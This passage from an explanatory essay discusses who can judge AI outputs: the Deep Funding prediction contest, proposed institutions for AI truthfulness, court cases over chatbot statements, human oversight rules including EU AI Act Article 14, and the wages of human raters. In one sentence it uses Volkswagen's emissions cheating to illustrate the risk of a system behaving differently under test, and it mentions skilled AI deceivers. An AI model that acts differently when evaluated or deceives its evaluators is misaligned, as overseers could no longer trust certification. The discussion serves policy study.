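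Shortly before the original deadline, the contest's organisers extended it and published the hidden answers for those three projects. Ash then studied his model's errors and wrote instructions telling a language model that three items deserved about 20% each, the figure the jury had given them. His public error fell from 0.36 to 0.0753. The final ranking was to use other judgments the organisers had held back, so the public scores are a poor guide to which model will win.

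The earlier trial also gives little sign that models learned much from the jury. Gasquez had nine language models make 612 comparisons, and the resulting weights, which used no jury data, led the public leaderboard most of the time. Adding the jurors' comparisons did not improve the score. He also found that simply adjusting the weights to fit the jury's comparisons would have earned a place in the top three, though he says this approach "doesn't generalize at all". An organisation may therefore gain little from elaborate AI models for projects that jurors have already compared.

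A better test would use many new comparisons that no entrant has seen. Suppose one model correctly predicts jurors' choices 70% of the time and another 65%, and that exactly one of them is right on 15% of comparisons. An organiser would need roughly 470 new comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The organisers' update put the total for the whole round at about 500 judgments.

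### Learning the jury's habits

A model can also predict jurors well by learning their habits. In the contest thread, one entrant made his weights more and more unequal until Solidity alone had about 37% of the money, and his score improved at every step. The improvement may reflect Solidity's importance, but it may also reflect jurors' fondness for large multiples.

Yeung and colleagues expect a small jury to be noisy and possibly biased. In their model, a fully informed trader pushes a project's price to its true value plus the jurors' expected bias. If a project deserved 10% but jurors tended to give it 13%, the trader would buy until the price reached 13%. Yeung and colleagues hope to prevent this by hiding the jurors' identities, so that traders can't predict the bias and have to estimate the true value. That could work for the quirks of individual jurors. But traders can use the comparisons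 that organisers have published to learn about biases most jurors share, such as a preference for famous projects.

It isn't always clear what counts as a bias. The jury gave no money to Microsoft's programming language TypeScript for its part in Hardhat, a tool for Ethereum developers. bobs took this to mean that jurors were judging who needed funding rather than which software mattered most. A model that gives nothing to large companies might then reflect the jury's values or repeat its misreading of the question. Anas found almost no correlation (−0.13) between how many projects depend on a piece of software and how highly the jury valued it. Jurors gave the highest values to specifications and to the programs that run the network, and only moderate ones to some heavily used cryptography libraries, a ranking that an engineer worried about what would break might well dispute.

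### No independent answer

Nobody can check the jury's verdicts against an independent fact. Yeung and colleagues write that a project's true value "cannot be measured in practice". A close fit shows that a model agrees with the jury, and further comparisons can show whether other jurors would agree as well, but neither can show that the jury was right.

Some similar contests have factual answers. *Distilled Human Judgment Reifying AI Alignment* also announces one in which models look for cryptocurrency wallets that belong to bots. In *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, Mehta (2026) describes a challenge in which 11 models forecast how a grant round would divide $1.5 million. The best had an error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for random predictions. The organisers could look up the actual division afterwards, although it did not prove that the money had gone to the right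 projects.

In his notes, Gasquez asks what Deep Funding is trying to optimise and calls for hypotheses that evidence could prove wrong. He also asks why organisers don't skip the market and pay projects directly according to the jurors' comparisons. Dividing the money this way would be a good standard for the AI models to beat. New jurors could choose between two complete divisions of the money, one from the winning model and one from the comparisons alone, without knowing which was which.

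People could also make the final choice themselves. In the forum version of the retrospective, Mehta suggests giving decision-makers three proposed allocations and letting them pick the one closest to their own preferences. When several models match the jury's judgments equally well, this would at least leave the decision to someone who has seen how the models differ.

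## Who may judge, and who answers for the verdict

Deep Funding's jurors could direct money because the organisers had agreed in advance to follow their comparisons, although nobody had shown that the jurors were the best judges of software. A human verdict can get its authority from the judge's expertise, from how well the judges represent the people it affects, from a procedure people accepted beforehand, or from liability, meaning somebody will pay if the verdict is wrong.

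The verdict on an AI's answer can depend on who judges it. Suppose a water company's chatbot tells a customer that her tap water is safe to drink. The latest test found 8 micrograms of lead per litre, and the legal limit is 10. A toxicologist would probably call the statement false, since researchers know of no level of lead that is harmless to children. A panel of residents might weigh a small risk against the price of new pipes and call it true. A regulator would find that the water complies with the limit. The company's chief engineer, who could face a lawsuit, might refuse to sign any statement containing the word "safe".

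All four have the same test result, but they disagree about what "safe" means. An arbiter has to decide whether the question is about toxicology, acceptable risk or the law. The toxicologist knows most about the harm to children, but that gives her no special standing to decide how much the town should spend. Liability gives the engineer a reason to be careful, but it doesn't make her any better at toxicology and may make her too careful to be useful.

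### Institutions to judge AI statements

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed institutions that would assess AI systems' statements. They worried that one system could tell personalised falsehoods to millions of people. Existing rules against lying often require an intention to deceive, and it is unclear how that requirement applies to a program.

Under one proposal, AI systems would have to be truthful rather than honest. An honest system, in this sense, states only what it believes. That is hard to enforce, because nobody can reliably read a system's beliefs, and training could teach a system to believe whatever falsehood earns a reward. A truthful system states only what is true, so a judge can check its statements against the world without knowing what it believes.

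Since no system is always right, Evans and colleagues would penalise only "negligent falsehoods". A statement is a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system of its time, with the information it had, could feasibly have recognised this. A chatbot that gives a train's scheduled time is not negligent if the railway cancels the train without notice. A modern chatbot that repeated GPT-3's claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck would be negligent. The standard rises as AI improves, because judges compare each system with what AI can do when it makes the statement.

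Evans and colleagues propose that one body certify systems before release and another rule on statements that users challenge afterwards. Certifiers would need full access to a system and some assurance that the company released the version they had tested. Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests by running differently during them. Adjudicators would need records of conversations and the power to impose penalties. Evans and colleagues also suggest organisations similar to consumer groups, which would try to get released systems to state falsehoods and would publish the results.

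The number of cases could be manageable. If AI systems make a billion statements a day and users challenge one in a million, adjudicators will face 1,000 cases a day. If each adjudicator decides five a day, the institution would need 200 of them. If users challenge one in 10,000, it would need 20,000 and would have to hand most cases to AI judges.

Competence may be harder to find. Evans and colleagues want evaluators to understand any important topic at least as well as the systems they judge. Evaluators who understand less must either penalise claims they can't verify, which deprives users of true ones, or assume those claims are right. AI systems already exceed their evaluators' understanding in parts of mathematics, where Lean provides a check that few other subjects have.

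### Errors and capture

The main objection is that any arbiter of truth will make mistakes, and an official one can make them last. In a scenario Evans and colleagues describe, a political group appoints sympathetic judges, later judges treat their rulings as precedent, and AI evaluators approved under those rulings repeat the original judges' slant after they have gone.

The first protection Evans and colleagues propose is a narrow standard that catches gross falsehoods and leaves disputed questions open. An AI system could make almost any claim if it admitted that others disagree. It could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist thinks otherwise. Evans and colleagues would regard it as a warning sign if the standard banned an opinion no matter how carefully the system qualified it. They would also let developers present evidence, and they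 would treat many verdicts as provisional and reopen them when the evidence changes. Courts, which allow appeals, are one model, and Wikipedia is another.

They are less sure about having several bodies. If a political group has a 10% chance of capturing each of three bodies, independently, it has a 27% chance of capturing at least one but only about a 3% chance of capturing two or more. Three bodies are therefore safer than one if a penalty needs two of them to agree, but more dangerous if any one can impose it alone.

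The exemption for qualified claims protects dissent, but developers could exploit it by having a system attach "some experts disagree" to every sentence. Evans and colleagues expect users to find this irritating and choose other systems. They concede that qualifications may not protect people from a very skilled deceiver.

No country seems to have built such institutions, but courts have judged individual AI statements under older laws. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could apply for a bereavement fare after buying his ticket. The tribunal called this negligent misrepresentation and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was easy to judge because the airline's website stated the correct policy.

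In 2025 a Georgia court dismissed radio host Mark Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. Among other reasons, the judge cited the journalist's disbelief of the story and OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. A general warning is much weaker than the qualifications Evans and colleagues have in mind, because it doesn't identify which statement to doubt.

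Governments can also set standards of truth through what they buy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered American federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. People will disagree about whether that makes a model more truthful, but a government decided what counts as neutral, which is close to the situation Evans and colleagues feared.

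### Responsibility without control

Liability can also fall on someone who had no real chance to judge. Suppose an official's employer requires her to approve 100 AI-written decisions on welfare benefits every day, and a proper check takes 20 minutes. In eight hours she can check 24 of them, so she has to sign the other 76 unread. If five of the 100 are wrong and she catches 70% of the errors in the files she checks, she will stop about one bad decision a day and sign the other four.

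Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's individual decisions. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" oversight. Green found little evidence that people can provide the protection these documents promise.

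An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Discretion lets people overrule an algorithm, but they often do so in the wrong cases. Green cites evidence that American judges frequently detained defendants whose risk scores came with a recommendation for release, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The documents that call for meaningful oversight don't define it. Some regulators suspect that people are rubber-stamping decisions when they rarely disagree with the algorithm, but a count of disagreements doesn't show whether the people were right.

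Green also complains that these rules make bad systems look acceptable. An agency that would otherwise have to defend its algorithm can point to the person who makes the final decision, and blame that person if something goes wrong. Detroit police arrested a man after a false match from facial-recognition software. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in the investigators' position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

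Courts have relied on the same reassurance. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld the sentence in that case because the lower court would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court should have examined its quality more closely.

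He would put the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to publish its reasons, including evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win approval in a democratic review. He says officials who don't trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections should improve it or stop using it.

As a general rule, that last step goes too far. Swedish radiologists often overruled their AI system, and a large randomised trial found that the combination still worked well. Green wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence, but very few of them could. Democratic review would not supply it either, since voters and legislators can approve a bad system, though they would at least know who had chosen it.

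### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, lending, education and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee such a system while it is in use. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must supply it in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it.

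The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, such as facial recognition in a public square. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 9%. If they tend to be fooled by the same resemblance, the figure could be close to 30%. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, so a case like the one in Detroit could fall outside it.

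None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

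The same regulation softened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support this.

The AI Act puts the duty concerning automation bias on providers. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that this division of responsibility doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggested that awareness is also a weak remedy.

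Another article of the Act requires the organisation that uses a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It sets no limit on how many decisions each overseer handles. The official with 100 files could therefore have a stop button, a training certificate and full authority to overrule the AI, but less than five minutes per file.

### Advice and accepted drafts

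*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) proposes a way to record what an engineer's signature covers when AI has contributed to the work. It separates two arrangements that people often lump together as having a "human in the loop". In one, AI gives advice, which stays labelled as advice, and an authorised person produces the document or decision. In the other, AI produces a draft, which becomes official only when an authorised person accepts it. Both require a record of who decided, on what authority and why, and of what the AI contributed.

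Tan tried this on a structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, which he divided into 17 tasks. Six were human judgments with AI advice, and four were AI drafts that a person had to accept. Established software did another six without any AI. For the remaining task, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that generated the part's shape, and an automatic checker accepted the program after 23 tests. A person then had to judge only what the checker couldn't, such as whether the shape suited the purpose of the analysis.

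The rules also stopped the software from automatically passing a result that looked safe. The calculated stress in one component was 246.5 megapascals, far below the material's limit of 469. But a coarser version of the calculation had given 182.6, and the rules, fixed in advance, required the two to agree within 5%. The software therefore reported that the result had not settled and left the decision to engineering judgment.

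This arrangement is more informative than a rule that a person must review everything, because it shows what someone checked and against which requirement. But if reviewers look only at what the software doesn't cover, nobody will check a requirement that both lists leave out. Tan designed the framework and made the human judgments himself, in a single run, so the case shows that the framework is usable but not that it catches more errors.

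Tan says a recorded acceptance proves only that an authorised person accepted the draft: "Human authority does not imply human correctness". The distinction still matters for blame. If the record included the time the official with 100 files spent on each draft she accepted, it would show that nobody could have judged them properly in that time. Her employer would then find it harder to describe the decisions as hers.

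### Trust in science when nobody can answer

Scientists routinely put their names to results they can't check, as Hardwig's physicists did. Koskinen (2023) says in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that most philosophers who study this think it works only because scientists can trust one another. A climber can rely on a rope, but she can trust only people in this sense, because only they can betray her or answer for careless work. A biologist who doesn't understand her microscope can trust the engineers who designed it, because they understand it and took responsibility for it.

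Koskinen argues that many AI systems break this chain because their calculations are too fast and complex for anyone to follow, including the people who built them. In one of her examples, researchers designed a small, brightly coloured patch that makes image classifiers identify a scene containing it as a toaster, but they could only offer a theory about why. If a biologist uses such a classifier to sort images of cells, nobody can fully vouch for how it reached its results, or answer for the value judgments they may contain, such as how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid a miss.

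Some philosophers would treat the biologist and her software as a single extended agent, for which she is responsible. Koskinen finds that this doesn't help. If the biologist has to be able to monitor the software, she can't, because it is opaque. If she doesn't have to, she must answer for something she can't oversee, which is the same problem the benefits official has.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a different solution in 2018. They hold that scientists are justified in relying on an opaque process if it consistently gives reliable results. Scientists can establish this through tests, the process's record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge, all of which people can examine even when they can't follow the process itself. Koskinen agrees that this describes well what scientists do, but objects that it replaces trust with reliance and leaves out who is responsible.

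The reliability view seems right about errors. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone knew how it worked, and patients could still hold them responsible for the dose. People can likewise answer for choosing an AI system, testing it on suitable data and setting the balance between misses and false alarms. That covers much of what Koskinen wants from an accountable agent. But nobody can promise that the system will work on data unlike the test data, and the gap she describes is real in such cases. The gap is much smaller for a theorem checked in Lean, because people understand the program that checks the proof.

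### The supply of judges

All of these arrangements need people competent to judge. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect such people to become scarcer, because people learn to check work by doing it as juniors, and firms are giving that junior work to AI. MIT Sloan adds, more hopefully, that beginners could use AI to practise and fit years of experience into months.

A shortage of experts would take a long time to appear. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts with 30-year careers, so that about 33 retire each year, and newcomers train for eight years. If firms halve their intake today, there will still be 1,000 experts eight years from now. The number will then fall by about 17 a year, and firms that change their minds will wait another eight years for the first additional experts.

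Experts may lose skill too, as the Polish endoscopists seem to have done after their clinics introduced AI. But the endoscopists studied had already learned the job, so their case is little evidence about people who never do it without AI.

The evidence on junior hiring is mixed. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, based on American payroll records. More experienced workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used Danish records up to 2024 and found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or working hours in 11 exposed occupations. The American result fits the worry about future checkers better, because it separates young workers from older ones. But higher interest rates and a correction after the pandemic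 hiring boom may explain part of the fall. Both studies predate today's much more capable models.

People on hourly contracts already do much of the judging that companies use to train and test AI. In January 2023 *Time* reported that workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling text for OpenAI, some of which described violence and sexual abuse. In September 2025 the *Guardian* reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplied raters for Google's AI products, paid American raters $16 to $21 an hour. One rater said that the time allowed for a task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, although a task could involve reading and fact-checking about 500 words.

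At $16 an hour, that change cuts the wage cost of a verdict from $8 to $4. Specialists cost far more. Mercor, a company that recruits them for AI developers, said in 2025 that it paid more than $85 an hour on average, which comes to over $42 for a half-hour judgment. A company that wants many labels has a strong reason to use the cheaper raters, even for questions that need a specialist.

*TechCrunch* reported in December 2024 that raters working on Google's Gemini could no longer skip a prompt just because it needed specialist knowledge. They had previously been able to skip prompts far outside their expertise. The new instructions told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what knowledge they lacked. If engineers don't keep that note with the rating, a layperson's guess about a heart drug goes into the dataset with the same weight as a cardiologist's verdict.
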